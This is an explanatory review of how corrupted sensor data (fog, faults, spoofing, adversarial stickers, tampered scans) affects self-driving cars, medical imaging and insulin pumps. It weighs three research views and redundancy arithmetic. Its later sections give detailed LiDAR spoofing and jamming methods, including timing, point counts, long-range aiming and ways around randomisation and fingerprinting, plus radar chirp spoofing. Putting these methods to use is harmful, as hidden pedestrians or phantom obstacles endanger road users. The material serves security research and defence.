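# Corrupted sensor signals in autonomous driving and medical systems: from false perception to wrong decisions

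## How sensor readings become driving and medical decisions

Self-driving cars, hospital imaging software and automated insulin pumps act on measurements from sensors. A car's computer steers and brakes based on camera images and laser and radar echoes, and an insulin pump sets a dose based on a glucose reading. A sensor stream is the continuous data from one sensor or one kind of sensor. Corruption is any change that makes a stream misrepresent the world, whether the cause is an attacker, tampering, a fault or fog. A corrupted stream causes harm only if the error survives later processing and changes what the car, the clinician or the pump does.

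### A pedestrian in front of a car

If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, the car needs roughly 15 metres to brake to a stop. That leaves about 25 metres, or a little under two seconds, to detect the pedestrian and start braking. In a modular system, the data pass through a chain of separate stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

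Cars use different sensors to detect pedestrians. Waymo's and Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, LiDAR and radar, while Tesla's cars rely on eight to eleven cameras without LiDAR, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A camera records the colour and brightness of incoming light, so it can capture the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry. Glare, darkness, fog and raindrops on the lens degrade the image.

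LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and outputs a cloud of 3D points. It supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses. The points are sparse, with gaps between scan layers. *AD²* (2026) lists dark and mirror-like objects among the objects LiDAR detects poorly.

Radar emits radio waves and derives an object's range, speed and angle from the echo. It works well in darkness and bad weather, but Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that reflective surroundings can scatter the signal and create ghost targets. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) reports that radar has lower resolution than cameras and LiDAR, which makes it hard to tell what kind of object returned the echo.

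Perception turns these measurements into objects. An object detector, usually a neural network, draws a box round the pedestrian and attaches a label and a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a set threshold. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label, so later stages lose context that might have helped, such as the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Sensor fusion then combines the camera's box with the LiDAR points and the radar echo from the same spot into one estimate of the pedestrian's position, with weights that depend on the design. The car usually finds its own position by matching satellite navigation or camera images against a detailed map.

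Tracking links the detections in successive frames into one moving object. If the detector runs ten times a second, it processes nearly twenty frames before the car must brake, and the tracker can keep following the pedestrian when detection fails in one or two of them. The track also gives the pedestrian's speed and direction. Prediction uses these to estimate the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, which here leads into the car's lane. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car that avoid a collision, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car slows, the next frame shows the pedestrian from a new distance, and the process repeats.

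Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a malfunction to the stage that caused it. But it also lets errors pass from one stage to the next. In the simplest version, each stage works from the previous stage's output, and the planner never receives the image. Once the system starts tracking a phantom pedestrian, the planner has no data to distinguish it from a real one.

### One network in place of the stages

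An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor input directly to a planned path or a control command. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. It fed a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image into a network with 29 hidden units, which output a steering direction.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end models still compute object positions, maps or occupied space on the way to a plan. They count as end-to-end because designers train the parts together for the final driving task, whereas in a modular system they train the detector and planner separately, each for its own task. In an end-to-end model, an engineer may not be able to read off an intermediate result such as "pedestrian, 38 metres" and check it.

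A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as two functions, a = H(F(x)). The backbone F merges the inputs x, which may include camera images, LiDAR points, a written instruction and the car's own speed. The head H turns the result into an action a, such as a series of points to drive through or a steering angle with throttle and brake values. Many of these models also write out an explanation. In some designs the language model produces the action itself, while in others it supplies only slow, general guidance ("yield to the pedestrian") and a faster planner works out the path.

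Waymo's system falls between modular and end-to-end designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder merges camera, LiDAR and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model interprets camera data in unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent. But the decoder also supplies signals for the check, so a false object in the fused scene could in principle cause errors in both the path and the check.

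### A chest scan and a glucose reading

Medical imaging is slower than driving and involves more people. For example, if a patient arrives at hospital short of breath with a suspected clot in the arteries of the lung, a CT scanner passes X-rays through the chest from many angles and computes cross-sectional images. The scanner outputs the images in DICOM, a standard from the 1980s that, as *Transforming Medical Imaging* explains, lets scanners, archives and workstations exchange images. The hospital then stores them in its picture archiving and communication system (PACS).

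An AI model receives a copy of the scan. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a study in which commercial software can take the scan from the archive, a router or the scanner. One tool is used to detect clots, and another measures the ratio between the heart's right and left ventricles, an indicator of strain. The result may appear as a mark on the image, as *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes for lung nodules, or it may only move the scan up the radiologist's reading queue, as *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes. The radiologist reads the scan and writes a report. The treating doctor weighs the report with symptoms and blood tests and decides whether to prescribe drugs against clotting. Treating a false clot exposes the patient to an unnecessary risk of bleeding, and missing a real one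 can be fatal. Several people therefore have a chance to notice an altered scan before treatment, though they may all be looking at the same altered image.

A glucose reading can determine an insulin dose without anyone looking at it. A continuous glucose monitor has a thin filament under the skin that reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells and produces a small electric current. The device converts the current into a glucose value every few minutes and sends it by radio to a pump or a phone. Some patients read the number and choose the dose themselves. In an automated system, a control program forecasts glucose levels and calculates the dose, and the pump delivers it. If the reading is falsely high, the patient may receive insulin that the body does not need, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and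 Suri, notes that perception in autonomous systems feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight. In this respect, an automated pump is more like a self-driving car than a radiology department.

### Where corruption comes from

A fault is a problem in the equipment itself, such as an aging laser that shortens a LiDAR's range, a camera knocked out of alignment, or a drifting detector element that leaves rings in a CT image. In natural degradation, the equipment works as designed, but conditions such as low sun, fog, mud on the sensor window or a patient moving during the scan make its readings unreliable. Car safety standards treat the two separately. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Possenti and colleagues deliberately call both "faults" because both corrupt the output. Their open-source toolkit reproduces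 94 symptoms of these faults in recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar.

A physical attack reaches the sensor through the same channel as the real signal. In spoofing, an attacker sends a false physical signal that the sensor registers as real, such as laser pulses that a LiDAR registers as an obstacle. An attacker can also change the scene, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. The stickers may form an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input calculated to make a model err. The camera then records the sign and stickers accurately, and the error arises only in the model that detects the sign.

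Attackers can bypass the sensor by altering stored or transmitted data. They can edit a scan in the archive, change a glucose value on its way to the pump, or tamper with the software that processes a car's camera images. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) maps such entry points through the layers of a car, including poisoned data in the fusion stage and forged messages from other vehicles.

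The symptom alone often does not reveal the cause of a corrupted signal. Possenti and colleagues list camera pixels permanently damaged by a strong outside light, such as a LiDAR laser, and the damage would look much the same whether or not anyone intended it. Intent still matters because an attacker can target the sensor on which one system depends most and wait for the moment when an error would do damage, whereas fog affects every car on the road alike.

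### What the attacker knows and can reach

Any attack experiment makes assumptions about the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI models by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can calculate which small change to an input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the trained parameters. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. However, a black-box attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing the target model's internals, by computing a perturbation on a different model and using it on the target.

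An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of its AI model. Physical access can mean touching the sensor, but an attacker targeting a car on a public road may need only a line of sight from the pavement or a sign within reach. Network access means being able to get into the hospital's network, the pump's radio link or the car's internal data connections. Someone inside a hospital network can replace an image without knowing which AI model will process it. Conversely, the success of a white-box attack that adjusts every pixel of a digital image is weak evidence that a stranger could succeed with a printed sticker.

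### Measuring a wrong detection and a wrong decision

In ISO 26262's terms, a fault can cause an error, meaning a wrong value, and an error can cause a failure, meaning that the system no longer does what it should. Research on attacks has often measured the error and left readers to infer the failure. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on modular vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that success against one component does not guarantee any system-level effect, such as a collision or a needless stop.

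Studies usually measure the error by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. *Navigating Threats* (2024) gives a typical version for LiDAR, which divides the number of fake obstacles that the detector reports with sufficient confidence by the number that the attacker injected, regardless of whether the car brakes.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors also make a car run them. The researchers printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and control, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The most effective pattern had a success rate of 71.2%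 against the detectors, but the car never crossed the stop line with any of the patterns. Most of the misses happened far from the sign, and the car was already tracking it by the time it had to brake.

The 71.2% attack success rate is an average over nine distance bands, and the detector found nothing beyond 20 metres even when the sign was clean. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the clean sign is about 66%. The stickers therefore accounted for very little of the 71.2%, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a clean baseline. Stop-sign attacks can still be dangerous. When the same researchers redesigned the attacks around the behaviour of the whole vehicle, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70%.

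The common measure for planning is displacement error, the distance between a model's planned path and the driver's recorded path. Average displacement error is the mean over all T time steps, ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖, where p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t and pₜ is the recorded one. Final displacement error is the distance at the last step. An error of half a metre can be harmless in a wide lane but can cause a collision when a pedestrian is that close to the car.

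Collision rate, the number of collisions divided by the number of trials, comes closer to what people care about, but it can be based on very few trials. *Navigating Threats* cites an experiment with ten, where a single crash changes the rate by ten percentage points. The term also has two meanings, both used in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026). The first is based on planned paths that would overlap a road user in a recording, and the second on how many of 913 simulated scenes have the car hitting something with its front or side.

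The two meanings correspond to two kinds of test. An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording that doesn't change in response to the plan. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop scoring penalises a plan that differs from the human driver's but is just as safe. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the vehicle and so changes what it senses next. A small error can then grow from frame to frame, or the car can recover from it.

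Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving models and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest displacement error had the second-worst driving score. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results give no reason to rely on one. Open-loop scores that account for collisions, road boundaries and progress correlated much more strongly with driving score (rank correlation 0.90 across eight models). The benchmarks did not include attacks, so these results do not show how well such scores predict driving performance when the input is corrupted.

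The distinction also applies to medicine, though unevenly. A diagnosis does not change the scan, so a stored image is a fair test of whether a model misreads it, but not of whether a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. An insulin dose affects later glucose readings, so replaying a recorded night of them cannot show a pump lowering a patient's blood sugar in response to a false reading. Testing that requires a simulated patient or a clinical trial.

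## Three views of how much one corrupted sensor matters

Researchers broadly agree that a wrong detection does not always lead to a wrong decision. They disagree about how often it does and which causes of corruption deserve the most effort. The literature on driving contains three main positions, which overlap. For example, some of the security researchers who build attacks are also among the sharpest critics of how their field measures those attacks.

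### One false stream can be enough

Many security researchers think that corrupting a single sensor can make a car misperceive the road even when its other sensors work perfectly. One reason is that neural networks fail in ways people would not predict. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a patterned patch on the road that made one camera-LiDAR model miss nearby objects, even though the LiDAR data were clean. A different model was unaffected. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that randomly scattered false LiDAR points fooled detectors about as well as points arranged in the outline of a car.

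Fusion can miss such mistakes, even though the other sensors' readings should conflict with the false ones. A fusion model does not necessarily give its sensors equal weight, and one sensor often cannot check what another measures. For example, a camera does not measure distance, so false LiDAR points anywhere along the line of sight to a real car are consistent with the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues report that fusion stopped spoofing that did not account for the camera, but that all eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable to spoofing that placed points along this line of sight.

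Cheng and colleagues attack the camera instead. It contributes less than LiDAR to 3D detection, but an attacker can target it with a printed patch, without laser equipment. Once a network has combined image and LiDAR features, an error in the image affects the combined features. They argue that "the weakest link of fusion models depends on their most vulnerable modality". If so, adding a sensor can also give attackers another way to compromise the system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, notes that fusion also has to align the sensor streams in space and time, so an attacker can disrupt it by delaying one stream, without faking any object.

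Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues note that prediction can turn a fake vehicle at medium range into a forecast collision close to the car.

Cheng and colleagues' main results are detection scores, which don't show what a whole car would do. Hallyburton and colleagues also tested how their attack affected tracking and control in a simulator, using the driving software Apollo from the Chinese company Baidu.

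### Most errors stop before they cause harm

Many safety engineers start from the whole vehicle and ask which errors would change its behaviour. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, Weast (2020) argues that "sensing failures only matter if they could lead to a safety incident". A detector that finds a pedestrian in 59 of 60 frames has made one error, but the car may drive exactly as it would have without the error. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road may not change its driving either.

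Weast treats phantom objects mainly as a matter of comfort, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, warns that braking hard for a phantom object at high speed can be dangerous when another car is following.

The engineers' main safeguard is redundancy, meaning that more than one component can do the same job. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes Shashua, the company's chief executive, comparing redundancy to carrying both an iOS and an Android phone: "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" Mobileye's design has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and LiDAR. Each builds its own model of the scene, and the company runs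 separate test fleets to show that each can drive a car without the other.

Mobileye contrasts this with ordinary fusion, in which all the sensors feed one model of the scene. Weast makes the same distinction, and doubts that a single channel designed to need every sensor would cope with mud on the front camera. On this point the safety engineers' view is close to that of Cheng and colleagues. The engineers trust separate channels, but not every car that has several sensors.

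Waymo's system merges data from its sensors in one encoder, and the company also relies on having several kinds of sensor. Waymo (2026) describes LiDAR and radar as "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called them "an additional safety net" in an interview with Fortune (2025). Both statements concern poor visibility and extreme weather, so they are not evidence about deliberate attacks.

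Filtering over time is another safeguard, and some security researchers agree with the engineers on this point. In the stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues, the car was already tracking the sign by the time it had to brake. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-reading systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time and the system gets ten independent chances, the sign stays hidden through all ten only about 35% of the time.

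These researchers also think that the field has too little evidence about whole systems. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls the general lack of system-level evaluation "especially critical", and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still called for closed-loop tests on real hardware. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. That is a good reason to distrust high success rates, but the other 55 attacks might still work, and Wang and colleagues' own redesigned attack did make the simulated car run stop signs.

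In hospitals, the radiologist and the treating doctor provide much of the redundancy.

### Ordinary faults and weather deserve the effort

Other engineers would concentrate on what already happens to sensors every day without an attacker. Their approach draws on ISO 21448, also known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), the standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough. They look for the outside conditions that expose a system's limits.

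In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of the chip company NVIDIA tested a VLA driving model only with image noise, fog and extreme lighting. They chose these because rain, fog and glare occur in routine driving, whereas attacks calculated from a model's gradients "remain largely confined to academic settings". They add that SOTIF and US road-safety guidelines call for a system to cope with its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, and that fixed distortions make a test easier to repeat.

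They worry about silent failure. In morning fog, a model might stop detecting the car ahead and plan as if the road were clear, without any outside monitor registering the change. They share the complaint that researchers studying attacks mostly measure detection accuracy and neglect the path the car would take.

Possenti and colleagues extend the argument from weather to hardware, calibration and software faults. They note that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few examples of such faults. A gradual drift in calibration is particularly hard to notice because the car keeps operating and each sensor still appears to work normally. For example, a LiDAR misaligned by one degree would shift the measured position of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead about 70 centimetres to one side. Delays also matter. The longest camera delay in the team's toolkit is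 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 11 metres.

People who hold this view argue that every car encounters rain and low sun, and they expect very few to be attacked. A faulty glucose monitor that reads too high can also cause the same overdose as a tampered one. However, neither of these papers compares the harm from faults with the harm from attacks. Priyadershi and Frtunikj leave attacks to future work without dismissing them. Their remark about academic settings describes the present and doesn't predict what attackers will do once there are more driverless cars.

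### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that a camera misses a pedestrian 1% of the time, and so does a LiDAR. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera has missed).

If the camera and the LiDAR each miss an object 1% of the time and fail independently, both miss it 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Mobileye relies on this calculation when it describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the chances for each subsystem. But if whatever makes one sensor miss an object always makes the other miss it too, both miss it 1% of the time, the same rate as the camera alone.

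The calculation also assumes that the car brakes even if only one of its two sensors detects the pedestrian. Under that rule, the car also brakes when only one sensor reports a phantom. If each sensor independently produces a phantom 1% of the time, the car brakes for a phantom almost 2% of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces this to 0.01%, but the car then misses nearly 2% of real pedestrians.

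*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gets round this with three subsystems and a majority vote, so that one faulty subsystem can neither hide a danger nor invent one. The paper does not assume perfect independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs),

where c is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and invents one with probability at most p, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp². The six comes from three possible pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error.

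The squared term makes the approach attractive. The paper's target is one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours, and testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. With c close to 1, each subsystem can err about once in 100,000 hours and still meet the target, and engineers can realistically test for that rate. Weast similarly calculates that two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million hours.

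The result then depends on c, which a shared cause can make very large. In the example with 1% error rates, a cause that always defeats both sensors makes c 100. With subsystems that err once in 100,000 hours, it makes c 100,000, and the vote is then roughly as unreliable as a single subsystem. A shared cause can therefore remove more of the calculated benefit when the individual subsystems are more reliable.

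### Why fog and attackers break independence

Fog can correlate two sensors' errors even if nothing connects the sensors. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, and each sensor misses half of all pedestrians in fog but only about 0.5% otherwise. Each sensor still misses about 1% overall. In fog, both sensors miss the same pedestrian a quarter of the time, even if their errors in fog are independent of each other. Averaged over all driving, both miss about 0.25% of pedestrians, almost all of them in fog. That is 25 times the 0.01% we would expect if the 1% error rates were independent.

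*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* addresses this objection by arguing that fog affects the two sensors differently. A camera tends to miss real objects, while a LiDAR may report nonexistent objects because of particles in the air, so these opposite errors would rarely coincide. The paper also argues that a LiDAR reporting dangers everywhere would make the car slow down, so a needless stop would do little harm.

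This is only a partial answer, because fog also weakens the laser pulses that return from real objects. The fog simulation in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit removes distant LiDAR points and weakens the others, so a pedestrian could disappear from both the camera and LiDAR data. Radar is a better partner for the camera in fog. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly concludes that using different sensing principles can often minimise the influence of shared causes but cannot remove it.

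Shared causes can also lie in the software. Possenti and colleagues warn that a frozen frame or a late timestamp corrupts the data before fusion begins, so weighting the sensors may not help. They also worry about combinations such as fog and a misaligned sensor, though they derived these by combining known single faults rather than from recorded failures. Neural networks may share blind spots as well. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that independence between them "cannot be taken simply for granted", even when they use different sources of data. Its results do not directly cover systems that combine camera, LiDAR and radar, whose physical differences should help.

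An attacker can create a shared cause deliberately. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object designed to escape detection by both sensors at once. Khan's *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates the opposite attack, in which a false camera image and a matching cluster of false LiDAR points support each other. The 1% error rates come from ordinary driving and are a poor guide to either case, because the attacker has chosen the conditions in which both sensors fail.

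Filtering over time has the same weakness. The 35% figure for hiding a sign is correct only if the ten chances to detect it are independent, but a sticker is present in every frame. If it works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, so the sign may stay hidden much more than 35% of the time. Two radiologists reading the same altered scan are not fully independent either.

Redundancy can still make an attack harder, because fooling two sensors at the same place and time takes more skill, and perhaps more equipment, than fooling one. But multiplying the sensors' error rates does not measure how much harder the attack becomes.

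### The questions that divide the views

These views can all be partly right. A car might cope with nearly every error it meets in ordinary traffic and still fail against a skilled attacker. Where they do conflict, the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

1. Can an attacker corrupt the sensors of a moving vehicle? If attacks work only on parked cars in a laboratory, the case for concentrating on weather and faults is much stronger.
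2. Does combining several sensors stop the error, or can one sensor sway the fused result?
3. Do tracking, prediction and planning absorb the error? They can filter out a brief mistake but may enlarge a persistent one.
4. Are end-to-end and vision-language driving models more exposed? Much of the evidence for filtering comes from modular systems.
5. Are cars safer with several kinds of sensor or, as Tesla maintains, with cameras alone?
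6. Can someone alter a medical scan without radiologists noticing?
7. What do medical AI models and the clinicians using them do with a corrupted image? Human review is a safeguard only if clinicians overrule the model when it is wrong.
8. What happens when a medical device acts on a false reading and nobody checks it first?
9. Can a system detect a corrupted sensor and respond safely? Two sensors that disagree reveal a problem without showing which of them is wrong.
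10. What harm has corruption caused so far, and what do regulators require? A record dominated by faults and weather would support putting the effort there, though past incidents are a weaker guide to attackers than to fog.

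## Can an attacker corrupt the sensors of a moving vehicle?

An attacker can corrupt the LiDAR of a moving vehicle. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a car approaching at 60 km/h (37 mph), starting from about 110 metres away. However, a person was driving the car, and the evidence for radar and cameras comes from easier conditions.

### How a false laser return works

A LiDAR calculates the distance d to an object from the delay t between firing a pulse and receiving its echo, using d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. The echo from a pedestrian 40 metres ahead arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 133 nanoseconds, a basic LiDAR records a point at 20 metres instead. The attacker controls only the timing, so they can move the false point closer or farther along the beam, but not sideways.

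The simplest attack, which researchers demonstrated in 2015, captures the LiDAR's pulse and sends it back. It cannot create an object closer than the attacker. Suppose the attacker is 20 metres from the car and wants a false point at 10 metres. The false pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, and it takes 67 nanoseconds to travel the 20 metres. The attacker therefore has to fire at the same instant as the LiDAR, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire rather than waiting to capture its pulse.

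Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, which an attacker can predict. The first attack of this kind, in 2017, produced about ten false points. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), Cao and colleagues found in 2019 that simply spoofing points rarely fooled a machine-learning detector. They instead calculated patterns that the detector would mistake for a vehicle, and reported a 75% success rate. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that their false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo software.

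They needed a calculated pattern because a nearby car is hard to fake. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 20 degrees of the LiDAR's view at 5 metres but less than 3 degrees at 40 metres, and it returns roughly 64 times as many points at the shorter distance. According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), faking a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. The equipment in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could reliably produce at most 200 points. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, enough to imitate a car or a person without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

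### Why newer LiDARs are harder to fool

Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs, three from the first generation and six newer ones. They measured false points on seven of them. The Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that nearly all earlier studies had also used, was the only one on which they could arrange these points in a shape of their choice. They could not do so on another first-generation Velodyne because it fires two lasers at once, so the false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

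The newer LiDARs have features to stop the sensors on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires, so an attacker who guesses wrong by 10 nanoseconds puts the fake point 1.5 metres off. In the five models with this feature, the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses with a particular gap between them, and rejects returns that lack it. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but it would need more pulses, and the extra laser power could harm people's eyes.

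The team then simulated these errors to see whether object detectors would still report a false car up to 14 metres ahead. Without randomisation, five detector designs reported it in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered at least as much. One design reported the false car every time when trained on the public nuScenes dataset, but only 16% of the time when trained on Waymo's data. The nuScenes version would report a car based on just ten points. These rates come from a lenient test of the attack, which counted any detection that overlapped the false car's position as a success.

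Erasing an object is easier than creating one because the attacker only has to move the points off the object, and they can land anywhere. A rapid stream of laser pulses gives each measurement a false return at a random distance, which scatters the points that formed the object's outline. The attacker doesn't need to predict when the sensor will fire, so randomising its timing doesn't prevent the attack. In an outdoor test with nothing moving, Sato and colleagues hid five cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

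Fingerprinting is a better defence against erasure than against false objects. It reduced the success rate of erasure attacks by 63% on average, compared with 3% for false-object attacks. About a hundred false points still got through the fingerprint check. That can be enough for a detector to report a car, but removing a hundred points from a real car leaves most of it visible.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still ranks flooding a LiDAR with pulses among the most effective LiDAR attacks and reports that existing countermeasures do not reliably prevent missed pedestrians. A vehicle can also use LiDAR to locate itself by matching each scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that false points that change over time can mislead this matching even in cities and indoors, where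 the many real features had often defeated earlier attacks.

An attacker can also interfere with a LiDAR's electronics without using light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that electromagnetic interference can disturb the circuit that receives the laser echoes, the parts that steer the beam, and the sensors that monitor the device, even though manufacturers test for electromagnetic compatibility. Zhang and colleagues note that such interference can alter the point cloud or switch the LiDAR off. Distance limits the attack, since a radio signal weakens as it spreads and still has to get through the housing.

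### Hitting a LiDAR at 60 km/h

In most of these experiments, the attacker targeted a stationary LiDAR from a few metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), by largely the same team, reviewed earlier physical tests and found none with a target moving faster than 5 km/h or an attacker more than 15 metres away.

Aiming the beam is the main difficulty at longer range. At 100 metres, an error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target, and a roof LiDAR is often only about ten centimetres across. A wider beam is easier to keep on the sensor but spreads its light more thinly, which is a problem because the false pulses must be stronger than the real echoes. Daylight matters less than researchers once thought. An earlier team lost about a third of its false points by day, but Sato and colleagues saw no such loss at 10 metres with a well-focused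 beam. They suspected that the earlier beam had spread out too much.

The device built for the 2025 study finds a LiDAR and keeps a laser pointed at it from about 110 metres. In the tests, the device was beside a private road, 10 metres from a pedestrian who stood 2 metres outside the lane. A person drove a car with a roof LiDAR towards them at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed.

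The first LiDAR had timing randomisation but no fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time at distances from 70 to 30 metres, and 96% of the time from 30 to 20 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 metres, so the attack caused the misses there. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected a pedestrian in its lane 20 metres away would have no margin left.

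The team attacked the second LiDAR, which had fingerprinting, with a modified method that uses partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing. With everything stationary, this removed at least 96% of the points in a window large enough to hide a car. On the road at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline to their equipment missing some of the LiDAR's pulses. But at this distance, where the car would have to start braking, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% figure is no evidence that the attack worked there.

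They also created a false wall in front of a car that was moving at 60 km/h and used an older LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern. The wall had about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres but only about 400 in the last 10 metres.

The team tested the attacks on a small self-driving development vehicle with the same older LiDAR, running the open-source driving system Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle approached an inflatable car at 5 km/h and stopped 7 metres short. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. Both results are system-level effects. The review found no earlier physical test of LiDAR spoofing on a vehicle that was driving itself.

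### False and hidden objects on radar

Attacks on car radar are about as old as those on LiDAR. Yan, Xu and Liu presented contactless attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, including radar and ultrasonic sensors, at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2016.

Car radars usually transmit chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The difference f between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the distance, d = fc/2S, where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. Small changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give the object's speed.

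An attacker can create a false object by imitating the radar's chirps with a slight delay. The timing has to be very accurate, because an error of 20 nanoseconds shifts the object by 3 metres. The object's position also has to change from frame to frame to match its false speed. To hide a real object, the attacker adds interference around it. The radar sets its detection threshold according to the surrounding noise, so the threshold rises and the real echo falls below it. Hiding a real object while creating a false one makes the object appear to move.

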